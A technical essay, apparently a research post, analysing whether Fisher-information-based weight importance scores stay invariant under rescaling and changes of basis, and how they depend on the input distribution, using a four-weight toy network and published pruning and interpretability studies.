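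In practice, F_ii is estimated from a sample of inputs, with labels drawn from the model. *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (Soen and Sun, 2024) compares two estimates, one that averages squared first derivatives of the log-probability and one that averages negative second derivatives. The second-derivative estimate can be negative, and it is justified only for smooth activations, which rules out ReLU. By the paper's formula, the variance of the first-derivative estimate is proportional to the fourth power of the output's derivative with respect to the weight. Rescaling therefore changes the typical error and F_ii by the same factor, so the percentage error stays the same. In the four-weight network, an estimate of the entry for u2 from 1,000 samples has a typical error of about 13 percent, whether u2 is 1 or 10. If both versions of the network receive the same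 samples, the two estimates of importance agree apart from rounding.

### One random probe of the Hessian

The *Optimal Brain Damage* score, ½ w_i² H_ii, is just as invariant as Fisher importance when H_ii is exact. Gonon and colleagues prove this, having found no published proof, but they also show that a standard way of computing the score destroys the invariance. The method draws a random vector z whose entries are +1 or −1, multiplies H by it, and multiplies each entry of the result by the matching entry of z:

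z_i (Hz)_i = H_ii + the sum over j ≠ i of H_ij z_i z_j.

The extra terms average to zero over many random vectors, but Gonon and colleagues, like others who want a fast score, draw only one. Rescaling divides H_ij by λ_i λ_j rather than λ_i², so multiplying by w_i² no longer cancels the effect of rescaling. The estimate was not invariant to rescaling in any of their experiments.

The second neuron of the four-weight network, taken by itself, shows how severe this problem can be. Its Hessian has rows (8, 2) and (2, ½) when the neuron's weights are (1, 4), and rows (0.08, 2) and (2, 50) when they are (10, 0.4). The estimate depends on whether the two random signs agree.

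| Weight | Exact score | Estimate at (1, 4) | Estimate at (10, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u2 | 4 | 5 or 3 | 104 or −96 |
| v2 | 4 | 20 or −12 | 4.16 or 3.84 |

Averaging over n vectors reduces the error only by a factor of √n. The error for u2 is 100 times larger after the rescaling, so matching the original accuracy would take 10,000 times as many vectors.

Multiplying each random sign by its weight before applying H, and then multiplying the result entry by entry by those same products, restores the invariance. Every term then has the form w_i w_j H_ij z_i z_j, which rescaling does not change. The estimate becomes 8 or 0 for both weights at both settings. It is still noisy, but the noise no longer depends on the scale.

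### Damping

Adding a constant δ to the diagonal turns the importance of a weight into

w_i² F_ii + δ w_i².

The second term is squared weight magnitude, which depends on scale. With δ = 0.01, the score of u2 rises from 8.01 to 9 when u2 grows from 1 to 10, and to 10,008 when u2 grows to 1,000.

Plain Fisher importance needs no damping, but the score that lets the remaining weights adjust to compensate for the deletion does, because it divides w_i² by the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of F (omitting a factor of ½), and F has no inverse in a ReLU network.

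In the four-weight network, damping then determines the whole ranking. To first order, raising v2 from 4 to 8 compensates for deleting u2, because the step (−1, 4) has a Fisher length of zero. Without damping, the score for deleting u2 would therefore be zero, although no value of v2 can actually restore the neuron's output once its only incoming weight is zero. With a small δ, the score is about δ(u² + v²), which is 13δ for the weights of the first neuron and 17δ for those of the second. The second neuron now ranks higher, although its Fisher importance is less than half that of the first. Balancing both neurons changes the scores to 12δ and 8δ, which reverses the order again. Methods that treat each layer separately avoid this problem because they never adjust incoming and outgoing weights together.

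Damping preserves invariance only if the added matrix transforms along with F. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* tests this for changes to a model's internal activations instead of its weights. Converting the damping matrix to the new coordinates gave a direction that matched the original to within 10⁻¹², while resetting it to the identity changed the direction by an amount comparable to its own size. For weights, one could add a fixed percentage of each F_ii instead of a fixed constant. This respects rescaling but leaves zero entries undamped.

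### A Fisher-based sharpness measure that drifts

Damping may also explain why a sharpness measure published in June 2026 changed under rescaling. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of F⁻¹H, which rescaling would not change if F had an inverse. But they compute the sum of H_ii / (F_ii + δ), where δ is the damping and H_ii is estimated from random probes. They report that when they rescaled the layers of a network without changing its function, the ordinary trace of H rose dramatically, while their measure drifted much less.

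They attribute the drift to the empirical diagonal, which they say does not transform as a metric should. But an exact diagonal does transform correctly under rescaling. H_ii and F_ii both fall by a factor of λ_i², so their ratio stays the same. This holds whether the labels are sampled from the model or observed. (Their formula samples them, although "empirical Fisher" normally refers to observed labels.) The remaining possible causes of the drift are the random probes and the damping.

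Their tables suggest damping, although this is an inference and they don't report it. On MNIST, the Fisher-based value is about 500 times the ordinary trace in nearly every row: 12,284.6 against 24.6 for one batch size, 71,656.1 against 143.7 for another, and 3,895.4 against 7.8 for Adam. The ratio differs noticeably from 500 only where the trace is below 2, and rounding to one decimal place can explain those differences. A δ of about 0.002 would produce this constant ratio if nearly every F_ii were far smaller. On CIFAR-10, the ratio is 430 to 484 with stochastic gradient descent and 191 to 246 with Adam, which would also fit if some F_ii were large enough to affect it.

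Ahmed and colleagues state a damping constant of 10⁻⁶, which counts against this reading, and they explain the proportionality by saying that F is roughly a multiple of the identity. But the first layer of their MNIST network alone has 784 × 256 = 200,704 weights, and an F_ii of 0.002 for each would add about 400 to the trace of F. The traces of H in the tables range from 0.4 to 176, and for a well-fitted network the two traces should be similar. In one run, the trace of H fell from 30.8 to 0.4 during training while the ratio stayed near 500, so F would have had to stay constant as H shrank 77-fold. It seems more likely that the damping constant was larger than stated.

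Damping would also produce the reported drift. Take a weight with H_ii = F_ii = 0.0001 and δ = 0.002, which contributes 0.0001 / 0.0021, or about 0.05. Rescaling the weight to a tenth of its size raises both entries to 0.01, and the contribution becomes 0.01 / 0.012, or about 0.83. H_ii grows 100-fold and the contribution about 17-fold. Without damping, the contribution would stay at 1. If this explanation is right, the MNIST results are little evidence that Fisher-based sharpness predicts performance on new data better than the ordinary trace, because the two are almost proportional.

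### Observed labels and recycled accumulators

Rescaling changes the gradient in the same way for every label, so the empirical Fisher, which uses observed labels, is as invariant as the true Fisher. Kim lists diagonal Fisher estimates among the quantities that can change between equivalent networks, which is true of F_ii alone but not of w_i² F_ii. In a targeted test, Kim also found that normalizing gradients by the empirical Fisher diagonal made the three top-ranked heads the same before and after rescaling.

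The empirical Fisher matrix instead loses its connection with the output distribution. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and the label is always right. The squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit is then 0.01² = 0.0001, whereas the Fisher value is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. At a probability of 0.5, both are 0.25. The uncertain input therefore counts about 25 times as much as the confident one in the true Fisher matrix and 2,500 times as much in the empirical one, a difference that no test of invariance would reveal.

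Some methods also leave out the squared weight, which removes the invariance. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) scores groups of weights in language models by their average squared gradients alone. Berman and colleagues tested a score of this type, using model-sampled labels, on a small fully connected network and a small vision transformer, each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. Squared gradients alone did worse than magnitude in three of the four cases, and scores that combined F_ii with the size of the weight beat both in all four. *Less is MoE* found that squared gradients did better than magnitude in mixture-of-experts models, so which of the two is better seems to depend on the network.

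Computing squared gradients takes time, but the Adam optimizer already stores a running average of the squared gradient for each weight, called an accumulator. *Fishers for Free?* tests whether these accumulators can replace the Fisher diagonal. They differ from it because they use observed labels, include gradients from earlier settings of the weights, and square the average gradient of a batch instead of averaging the squares. Multiplying by the batch size roughly corrects for the difference in squaring. If two examples have gradients of 3 or −3 with independent random signs, the average square is 9. The square of their average is 9 or 0, which averages 4.5, and multiplying by the batch size of 2 recovers 9. This correction is exact on average when labels are drawn from the model, because the gradients then average to zero, but it is only approximate with observed labels.

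When used to prune VGG-13, an image classifier, the accumulators did slightly worse than the Fisher diagonal and much better than deleting weights at random. Random deletion was the only other baseline, so the test doesn't show whether the accumulators beat weight magnitude. The time they save varies by application, because computing the diagonal took about 14 hours for one application but only 2.5 seconds for pruning.

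None of these tests rescaled a network, and the accumulators have an obvious weakness there because they record past training. If the stored value for u2 is 8 and someone then rescales u2 from 1 to 10, the score goes from 8 to 800. Dividing the stored value by 100 corrects the score, but this requires knowing the rescaling factor. Resuming training would gradually refresh the average, but at the usual decay rate of 0.999, a gradient from 1,000 steps ago still has 37 percent of the weight of the newest. Most published models don't include the accumulators.

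Converting the accumulators doesn't make Adam's updates invariant either, as Kim found with the AdamW variant. Adam divides the gradient by the square root of the accumulator. When a weight grows by a factor of λ, the gradient and the square root both shrink by that factor, so the step stays the same size. To have the same effect on the function, the step would have to grow by a factor of λ.

### K-FAC and scores based on input activations

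Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps more of the Fisher matrix F than its diagonal. Let a be the vector of inputs to a layer, and let g_i be the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the summed input of neuron i. The gradient for the weight from input j to neuron i is a_j g_i. *Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks* (2022) explains that K-FAC assumes gradients in different layers are uncorrelated and a layer's inputs are independent of the derivatives g. Each layer's block of F then factors into A and G, the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ, and the diagonal entry for the weight from j to i is A_jj G_ii. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, the exact block has about 280 trillion entries, while A and G together have about 34 million.

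Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by λ divides its g_i by λ and multiplies its output by λ. G_ii therefore falls by a factor of λ², and the matching entry of A in the next layer rises by the same factor, so the importance of both the incoming and the outgoing weights stays the same. If a change of basis mixes the neurons, A and G transform as whole matrices, and the length of a change to the layer's weights stays the same. The diagonal approximation does not preserve this length, because it omits the off-diagonal entries required for the transformation.

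*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) proves this invariance only for the case where damping is absent or negligible. *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (2018) shows that it covers linear changes of basis and shifts in every layer except the output, but not some changes that the exact Fisher matrix handles, such as shuffling the entries of a weight matrix. In convolutional layers, according to *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016), the transformation must be the same at every position in the image. Ahmed and colleagues' suggestion that K-FAC could provide exact invariance under arbitrary reparameterizations is therefore too strong. Many of the covered cases are changes of coordinates, such as replacing a sigmoid with a tanh and adjusting the weights to match. They are symmetries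 only where the activation function carries the transformation from its input to its output.

Invariance does not make K-FAC accurate. Suppose x2 in the four-weight network is 2 or −1 with equal probability. The exact importance of u2 is 16 × ½ × 4 = 32. K-FAC multiplies the average of x2², which is 2.5, by the average of g², which is 8, and gets 20. Both the exact importance and the K-FAC estimate stay the same under any rescaling.

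Wanda scores a weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of its input. Up to a constant, this score is the square root of K-FAC's importance without the factor G_ii, and that omission makes it only partially invariant. Rescaling the neuron that supplies the input multiplies the norm by λ and divides the weight by λ, so the score doesn't change. But rescaling the neuron that receives the input multiplies all its incoming weights by λ, and without G_ii to cancel this, their scores are multiplied by λ too. Rescaling therefore preserves the ranking of weights within an output row, but comparisons between rows are arbitrary.

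In the four-weight network with standard normal inputs, rescaling the second neuron by a factor of ten changes the ratio of Wanda's scores for u1 and u2 from 3 to 1 to 3 to 10. The ratio for v1 and v2, which feed the same output, stays at 6 to 4. Deleting the same share of weights from every row avoids the problem, but it never treats one row as less important than another.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) scores whole neurons by the variance of their output times the squared length of their outgoing weights. Rescaling a neuron by λ multiplies the variance by λ² and divides the squared length by λ², so the score does not change. The score equals the average squared change in the next layer's summed inputs when the neuron's output is replaced by its mean. If the next layer is also hidden, rescaling its neurons changes these outgoing weights and therefore the score.

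### Single weights in attention heads

K-FAC and the full matrix both keep the lengths of changes to a value matrix when the basis inside the head changes. This helps less with ranking weights than one might hope. Consider the network

f(x) = (a1 b1 + a2 b2) x,

which passes x through two channels with no activation function, as an attention head does between its value and output matrices. Let all four weights be 1, let x² average 1, and let the output have normal noise of variance 1. The derivative of f with respect to a1 is b1 x, so its diagonal entry is 1 and its Fisher importance is 1. The same goes for the other three weights.

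Rotating both (a1, a2) and (b1, b2) by 45 degrees turns each pair into (√2, 0). The function is still 2x.

| Fisher importance | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original basis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated basis | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

All eight numbers are correct. Deleting a1 leaves f(x) = x in the original network but f(x) = 0 in the rotated one, so the two deletions are different changes. Removing (√2, 0) in the rotated basis corresponds to removing (1, 1) in the original one, which deletes both a1 and a2. The original block of F for these two weights has a 1 in every position, so the joint deletion has length 4, as in the rotated network. The diagonal alone would give 2.

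The Fisher metric assigns an invariant length to each change in the parameters, but setting a weight to zero is a different change in each basis. Per-weight importance in attention layers would therefore depend on the basis even with the full Fisher matrix.

Changes of basis other than rotations can make the disagreement arbitrarily large. With (a1, a2) = (1, 1) and (b1, b2) = (1000, −998), the function is still 2x, but the importance of a1 is a million. Kim proves a similar result for LoRA adapters, which fine-tune a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to its weights. If the product has rank 2 or more, deleting one of its labelled components can change the product by any amount at or above its smallest singular value, depending only on the basis.

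The same difficulty affects queries and keys. *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) compares their joint rotation to a gauge symmetry, the physicists' term for a redundancy in a description. Rotary position encoding limits the mixing of weights to pairs of channels but doesn't remove it. In models with RMSNorm, rotating the residual stream also mixes the weights of the MLP matrices that read from it or write to it.

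Larger objects, such as whole heads, still have a well-defined importance. Kim also constructs a score from the gradient of the product of two matrices. The score stays the same under any invertible change of basis between the matrices, but Kim notes that it doesn't assign importance to individual components. A finer division requires some other criterion for choosing directions in parameter space, as in methods that look for parameter components.

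## Whether dependence on the input distribution is a defect

Computing the Fisher matrix, even exactly, requires choosing an input distribution q(x). One can object that this makes Fisher importance arbitrary, as weight magnitude is, because the function determines neither the input distribution nor the scale of the weights. A defender can reply that a weight's importance is always relative to some set of inputs, and that using data allows a kind of invariance that measures based on weights alone cannot have.

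### A Fisher matrix for each input

For a single input x, let F(x) be the average of g g^T over outputs y drawn from the model's distribution at x. The full Fisher matrix F is the average of F(x) over q(x), and the Fisher importance of weight w_i is the average of w_i^2 F_ii(x) over the same distribution. In the four-weight network, each weight of the first neuron has importance 36 x1² at input x if x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. Each weight of the second neuron has importance 16 x2² if x2 is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging over independent standard normal inputs halves the coefficients, giving importances of 18 and 8.

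The proof that rescaling leaves Fisher importance unchanged does not require averaging over inputs. The identity g(Dθ) = D^{-1} g(θ) holds for every input and output separately, so w_i^2 F_ii(x) is invariant at each x. Any fixed rule for combining these values over inputs, such as a weighted average, a median or a maximum, therefore gives an invariant measure.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
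| Independent standard normals | 18 | 8 |
| The same, with the standard deviation of x2 doubled | 18 | 32 |
| Equal mixture of these two distributions | 18 | 20 |
| The single input (1, 1) | 36 | 16 |
| Maximum over inputs between −1 and 1 | 36 | 16 |
| The same, with x2 allowed to reach 2 | 36 | 64 |

Rescaling doesn't change any number in the table, but the second neuron ranks above the first in half the rows. With normal inputs, the order flips when the standard deviation of x2 exceeds 1.5 times that of x1. Invariance therefore cannot determine q, and the uniqueness theorem of Montúfar and colleagues doesn't either.

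The choice of input distribution q can change the order of two weights only if their order differs from one input to another. A weight that is at least as important as another at every input is at least as important under every q. For example, if both neurons read x1 instead of separate inputs, their importances at each positive x1 would be 36 x1² and 16 x1², and no q could rank the second neuron above the first.

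### Symmetries that hold only on the data

Suppose that x1 and x2 are equal throughout the data, perhaps because someone recorded the same measurement twice. The two hidden neurons then output 3 max(0, x1) and max(0, x1), and the network computes 10 max(0, x1). Raising v1 from 2 to 3 and lowering v2 from 4 to 1 preserves this output, because 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. But the new network is a different function, because its output at (1, 0), an input that never occurs in the data, is 9 instead of 6.

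The change is a data-dependent symmetry. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes several sources of such redundancy in trained networks, including linear dependence between the activations in a layer, as in this example, and sets of ReLUs that are active on the same data points.

A Fisher matrix computed from these data detects the redundancy. A small step that raises v1 by one unit and lowers v2 by three changes the output by 3x1 − 3x1 = 0 at every positive input, so its Fisher length is zero. A metric computed from the weights alone cannot do this for every dataset. It would have to give zero length to the step (1, −3) in (v1, v2) for data with x1 = x2, and to any change in v2 alone for data in which x2 is never positive. If squared lengths are quadratic and never negative, any sum of zero-length changes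 also has zero length, so the metric would give zero length to every change in v1 and v2. A metric that treats networks as equivalent whenever they agree on the data must therefore depend on the data.

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show how large this kind of redundancy can be. They consider a two-layer network with H hidden units, n inputs, m outputs and a smooth activation, together with k data points, where k is smaller than H. Their construction has three steps:

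1. Choose k hidden units as compensators. Their activations on the k data points must form an invertible k × k matrix.
2. Change the incoming and outgoing weights of the other H − k units by any amount.
3. Solve for the compensators' outgoing weights that restore the original outputs on the data. Since the matrix is invertible, there is exactly one solution.

In the second step, (H − k)(n + m) weights can change freely. A network with 100 hidden units, 20 inputs and one output has 2,100 weights. With 10 data points, the family has 90 × 21 = 1,890 free dimensions, and with 90 data points it has 10 × 21 = 210.

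The fall from 1,890 to 210 exaggerates how much the extra data constrain the network. The construction fixes the compensators' incoming weights to keep the matrix invertible, and with 90 compensators this freezes 90 × 20 = 1,800 weights. Small changes to those weights would usually be harmless too, because the matrix would stay invertible and the outgoing weights could compensate again. Including them gives 2,090 free dimensions with 10 data points and 2,010 with 90, so each data point removes only one dimension.

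### The rank of a Fisher matrix computed from a sample

The same count follows from the rank of the Fisher matrix, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero length. For one input, F(x) = J^T I J, where J has one row for each of the m outputs, so F(x) has rank at most m. The sum of these matrices over k inputs has rank at most mk. In the network with 2,100 weights and one output, 10 data points therefore leave at least 2,090 independent directions of zero length. Bushnaq and colleagues derive a similar sum of gradient products for the Hessian of a loss that compares a network's outputs with its original ones.

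A language model makes a prediction at every position in a text, so each position counts as an input. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), a pruning method based on K-FAC, uses 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 positions. A full Fisher matrix estimated from one sampled output token per position would have rank at most 262,144, far below the 6.7 billion weights of LLaMA2-7B. Averaging over all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would raise the bound to about 8.4 billion. This exceeds the number of weights, so the bound would no longer guarantee any directions of zero length, though the actual rank could still be much lower.

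Approximations to F can lose the data-dependent invariance even when they keep invariance under rescaling. In the example with x1 = x2, the diagonal approximation gives the step (1, −3) a length of 4.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 9 instead of 0. K-FAC gives the correct length here, but in general it raises the rank. For the first layer of the 100-unit network with 10 data points, the exact block has rank at most 10. K-FAC's two factors can each have rank 10, so their Kronecker product can have rank 100. K-FAC can therefore give a positive length to changes that don't affect the network's output on any of the data.

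The argument from wider invariance also applies only to the lengths of changes, not to the importance of single weights. Moving from (v1, v2) = (2, 4) to (3, 1) leaves every output on the data unchanged, but if x1 is standard normal, the importance of the first neuron's weights rises from 18 to 40.5 and that of the second neuron's weights falls from 8 to 0.5. Both pairs are correct, because deleting v2 removes four tenths of the output in the first network and one tenth in the second. Similarly, the effect of deleting one entry of a value matrix depends on the basis. Someone who regards the two networks as equivalent must accept that single weights in them have no definite importance.

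It is doubtful that two weight settings should count as equivalent when they give nearly the same output only on particular inputs. Zhao and colleagues trained a second network to find data-dependent symmetries of a small sigmoid network. For one input, the changes it found moved the affected weights by a median of 12 percent and barely changed the output, but the same changes altered the output much more on new inputs.

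They also tested one layer of Pythia-1B, a public language model with about a billion weights. They changed the incoming weights of one hidden unit and adjusted the outgoing weights of other units to preserve the model's predictions on a 16-token text. The logits moved about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. Without the adjustment to the outgoing weights, the movement was 49 times larger. The affected weights changed by only 0.069 percent, so this is evidence of redundancy close to the original weights, not evidence that very different weights can give the same predictions.

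A Fisher matrix computed from those 16 tokens would give such changes almost no length. That would be correct if the model only ever processed that text, but for a model in general use it would be an artefact of the tiny sample. The matrix alone cannot show which case applies. More data can correct for a small sample, but they don't determine which inputs the sample should represent.

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude from their experiments with reset layers that researchers should prioritize data-based metrics, at least until someone finds an adequate data-free one. They expect a metric to stay nearly constant when a reset preserves the model's behaviour on test data, which is close to requiring invariance under data-dependent symmetries.

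### Candidates for the input distribution

Fisher importance is usually computed on the training distribution. Training adjusted the weights to those inputs, so the inputs are a reasonable guide to what the weights do. But developers of language models often keep their training data private, and many models are trained in several stages on different data. Fisher importance also averages over inputs in proportion to their frequency, so it gives low scores to weights that matter only on rare inputs.

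An engineer who compresses a model for use with medical records has more reason to care about medical records than about the model's training data. But nobody knows the deployment distribution in advance, and it differs between users and changes as they find new applications. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) experiments with the choice of calibration data, the sample of inputs used to decide what to prune. It compares broad text resembling the pretraining data with text from a specific domain, and it also tests models in seven languages after pruning them with only English calibration data.

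Mixing calibration data is a compromise for models with many uses. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) argues that data from a single domain bias importance towards features specific to that domain, so it combines ordinary language, code and mathematical reasoning. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) similarly argues that neither low-perplexity text, which is easily predicted, nor high-perplexity text, which is surprising, is enough for every capability. It fixes a perplexity range for each capability before pruning, which prevents researchers from adjusting the ranges to make the results look good.

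Someone still has to choose what proportion of the inputs comes from each distribution. If a share s comes from the distribution in which x2 has a standard deviation of 2, and the rest comes from the one in which x2 has a standard deviation of 1, the importance of the second neuron is 8 + 24s. The second neuron is more important than the first when s is greater than 5/12, or about 42 percent.

The ranking of neurons can also depend on how datasets are combined. Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, compare three methods: averaging the scores from each dataset, averaging the ranks, and pooling the data before scoring. With samples of equal size, averaging Fisher importance gives the same result as pooling, because F is itself an average over inputs. Averaging the square root of Fisher importance, which Berman and colleagues use, can give a different ranking from pooling, even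 though taking the square root doesn't change the ranking on a single dataset. For example, pooling the two distributions in equal parts gives √20 for the second neuron, which puts it ahead of the first neuron's √18. Averaging the second neuron's separate square roots, √8 and √32, gives √18, a tie.

Anyone can reproduce a standard reference distribution, such as Gaussian noise, without access to private data. But the scale of the noise is a convention, so the scores again depend on the choice of units, as data-free scores do. The network also has not been trained on such inputs. In Bar and Giryes's experiments, noise replaced images more successfully when the method scored untrained weights than when it trained the network before pruning.

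For a language model, text that the model generates could serve as the reference input distribution. Two models that compute the same function generate text with the same distribution if they start from the same prompts, so the importance measure is still invariant. But the choice of prompts is arbitrary, and the text a model generates may differ from the text people give it.

Worst-case importance is a weight's largest importance over all permitted inputs, so it doesn't depend on how probable those inputs are. It protects weights that matter on rare inputs. In the four-weight network, with inputs between −1 and 1, the worst-case values are 36 and 16, the squares of the path-magnitudes 6 and 4. In larger networks without biases, the squared path-magnitude is only an upper bound on worst-case importance.

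But the worst-case ranking depends on the set of permitted inputs, just as the Fisher ranking depends on q, and extending the range of x2 to 2 reverses it. For a language model, any string of tokens is a possible input. Searching them all is infeasible, and a single meaningless string could put a weight at the top of the ranking. The worst case also has no corresponding Fisher matrix. If the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), changing v1 by a and v2 by b has a worst-case squared length equal to the larger of 9a² and b², which no single matrix can reproduce.

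Finally, one can keep a separate value for each input instead of averaging. This loses no information and suits a researcher who wants to explain one output. But a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet training images would require about 15 trillion values (12 million weights times 1.28 million images). Pruning also deletes a weight for all inputs at once, so an engineer who prunes still has to combine the values.

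Liu and colleagues use whichever of two datasets gives more consistent rankings across independent samples when a group of neurons has low scores and a ranking that depends heavily on the dataset. One can measure consistency without deciding what the model is for. But a consistent ranking need not be relevant, since a dataset of one sentence repeated many times would give perfectly consistent rankings.

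### Agreement between rankings from different datasets

The choice of q would matter little in practice if different datasets gave nearly the same ranking. Liu and colleagues tested this by ranking the neurons in each MLP layer with a score based on their activations. The median rank correlation was 0.98 between two samples of the same text collection, but 0.62 between Wikipedia articles and *Wall Street Journal* news. Some neurons kept almost the same rank, while others changed rank substantially.

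These correlations are easier to interpret as overlaps. Suppose we delete the lower half of each ranking, and the ranks are related as they would be for two correlated normal variables. A correlation of 0.98 means that the two rankings share about 94 percent of their deletions, and a correlation of 0.62 means they share about 72 percent. Random rankings would share 50 percent.

Sampling error explains little of the difference. In another field, *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) ranked the parts of a model of atomic interactions using different amounts of one dataset. The rankings from about 146,000 and about 621,000 atomic configurations had a correlation of 0.9998.

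For comparison, *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* measured how much pruning changes the importance of the surviving parts. The rank correlation between importance before and after pruning was 0.95 to 0.98 when 10 percent of the model was removed, and 0.69 to 0.77 when half was removed. Switching from Wikipedia to newspaper text thus changed the ranking at least as much as removing half of a model did, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different scores.

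*The LLM Surgeon* comes closer to Fisher importance because its K-FAC estimate uses both activations and gradients. Its tests removed half the weights of OPT-125m, a small language model, using Wikipedia text in English, French, German or Italian to choose them. The French, German and Italian runs agreed with one another on 87 to 90 percent of the deleted weights. The English run agreed with the others on only 70 to 74 percent, where chance would give about 50 percent. Because the method prunes in several rounds and adjusts the remaining weights as it goes, early differences can lead to further ones, so these figures may understate the agreement between the initial rankings.

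The pattern is similar across tasks. *Less is MoE* compared the hidden dimensions that its squared-gradient score retained for each of eight benchmarks. The overlap was largest between two Chinese-language exams (69.6 percent), then two coding benchmarks (66.5 percent) and two mathematics benchmarks (65.3 percent). It was smallest between one of the Chinese exams and one of the coding benchmarks (53.6 percent). The overlap expected by chance equals the share of dimensions retained, so these percentages show which tasks are more alike but are not directly comparable with those for OPT-125m.

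Results from small models may overstate how much the important weights for different tasks overlap in larger models. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the share of important weights common to several tasks generally falls as models grow. But pairs of tasks with relatively high overlap in one model tend to have relatively high overlap in other models too.

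The least important weights seem to vary less from task to task. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, computed F_ii from one task's data and deleted the 10 percent of weights with the lowest F_ii. The pruned models also kept their accuracy on the other tasks, and the researchers conclude that the least sensitive weights are largely the same for every task. This evidence is indirect, because two different sets of weights could both be safe to delete.

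Their score also omits the squared weight, which can make rankings from different datasets look more alike than they should. If rescaling multiplies a weight by 10, its F_ii falls by a factor of 100 on every dataset. With extreme enough rescaling, these shared factors would dominate the rankings, and the weights with the lowest F_ii would be almost the same for any two datasets. Fisher importance includes the squared weight, which cancels these factors. High agreement between datasets doesn't prove that a measure is good, since weight magnitude gives the same ranking for every dataset.

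How strongly a neuron's rank depends on the dataset is partly reproducible. Liu and colleagues grouped neurons by the similarity of their weights and by how far their ranks moved between two datasets. When they replaced one dataset with a third, about 71 percent of the group assignments stayed the same. Part of that stability comes from the weights, which did not change.

A Fisher ranking is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs used to compute it. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) recommends that researchers release their calibration data, inspect them for anomalies and repeat their evaluations with several different sets. Recomputing importance scores with a second distribution would also identify the weights whose rank depends most on the input distribution q.

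## What reading mechanisms from weights requires of an importance measure

Reading a network's mechanisms from its weights requires an importance measure that identifies the parts of the weights that affect what the network computes, and identifies the same parts in every rescaled version of the network. When an engineer prunes with a poor measure, the drop in accuracy reveals the mistake, and retraining can often repair the damage. A researcher interpreting the weights has no such check, so a measure that selects the wrong weights leads to a false explanation that may look as plausible as a true one.

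### Choosing which neurons to keep

Replacing some of a network's neurons with constants leaves a simpler network to study. Variance-based pruning replaces the neurons whose outputs vary least. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* proves that rescaling can rank neurons with nonzero variance in any order. In the four-weight network with standard normal inputs, the outputs of the two hidden neurons have variances of about 3.07 and 0.34, so the method would replace the second. After the second neuron is rescaled by 10, its variance is about 34, so the method would replace the first. The paper's own score, which also counts the outgoing weights, is about 12.3 for the first neuron and 5.5 for the second, both before and after the rescaling.

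In a test with rescaling factors between 0.01 and 100, the neurons selected by variance before and after rescaling had a Jaccard overlap (the number selected both times divided by the number selected at least once) of 0.35. Random selection would give about 0.33. Selecting by the output-based score gave exactly the same neurons both times.

Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. When the same paper pruned part of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, and retrained it, every method, even random deletion, came within 0.7 points of the original 84.62 percent accuracy. A stricter test copies internal activations from a run on one input into a run on another, in both the original and the simplified network, and compares the two networks' outputs. On this test, the output-based score gave output probabilities consistently closer to the original network's, though the predicted class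 matched only slightly more often.

### Removing redundancy before reading

In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues propose dealing with redundancy before interpreting the weights. They argue that parameters with no effect on the output hide the structure of the computation, so a representation that is invariant to changes in those parameters should be easier to understand.

A behavioral loss identifies which changes to the weights have no effect. It is the average squared difference, over the training inputs, between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original. The training loss can't identify these changes, because two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same loss. Real networks are also rarely at a minimum of the training loss, whereas the behavioral loss is always at its minimum, zero, at the original network's weights.

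If the output is normally distributed with variance 1, the behavioral loss of a small change equals its Fisher length. For large changes, such as deleting u2 and v2 together, the two can differ, and the behavioral loss is more accurate. For language models, the researchers suggest using the KL divergence instead of the squared difference.

A small example shows why removing redundancy might help. Suppose x1 and x2 always have the same sign in the data. Both hidden neurons are then active on the same inputs, and the network computes 6 x1 + 4 x2 whenever they are active. We can add a connection of weight 1 from x2 to the first neuron and lower v2 from 4 to 2. The output on active inputs is then 2(3 x1 + x2) + 2 x2, which is still 6 x1 + 4 x2. Someone reading the original weights would find two separate mechanisms, but in the new weights they would find a neuron that combines two inputs. The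 extra connection is possible only because neurons that switch on together can be mixed without changing the output.

For fully connected ReLU networks, Bushnaq and colleagues show how to choose a representation in which each such degree of freedom removes at least one connection. Ordinary rescaling is the simplest case, in which a neuron is "mixed" only with itself. Their construction also covers linear dependence between activations, but in that case it doesn't determine a single representation. If x1 and x2 are equal throughout the data, either neuron alone can produce the output 10 max(0, x1), the first with v1 = 10/3 and v2 = 0, and the second with v1 = 0 and v2 = 10. Both versions are sparse, and the data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

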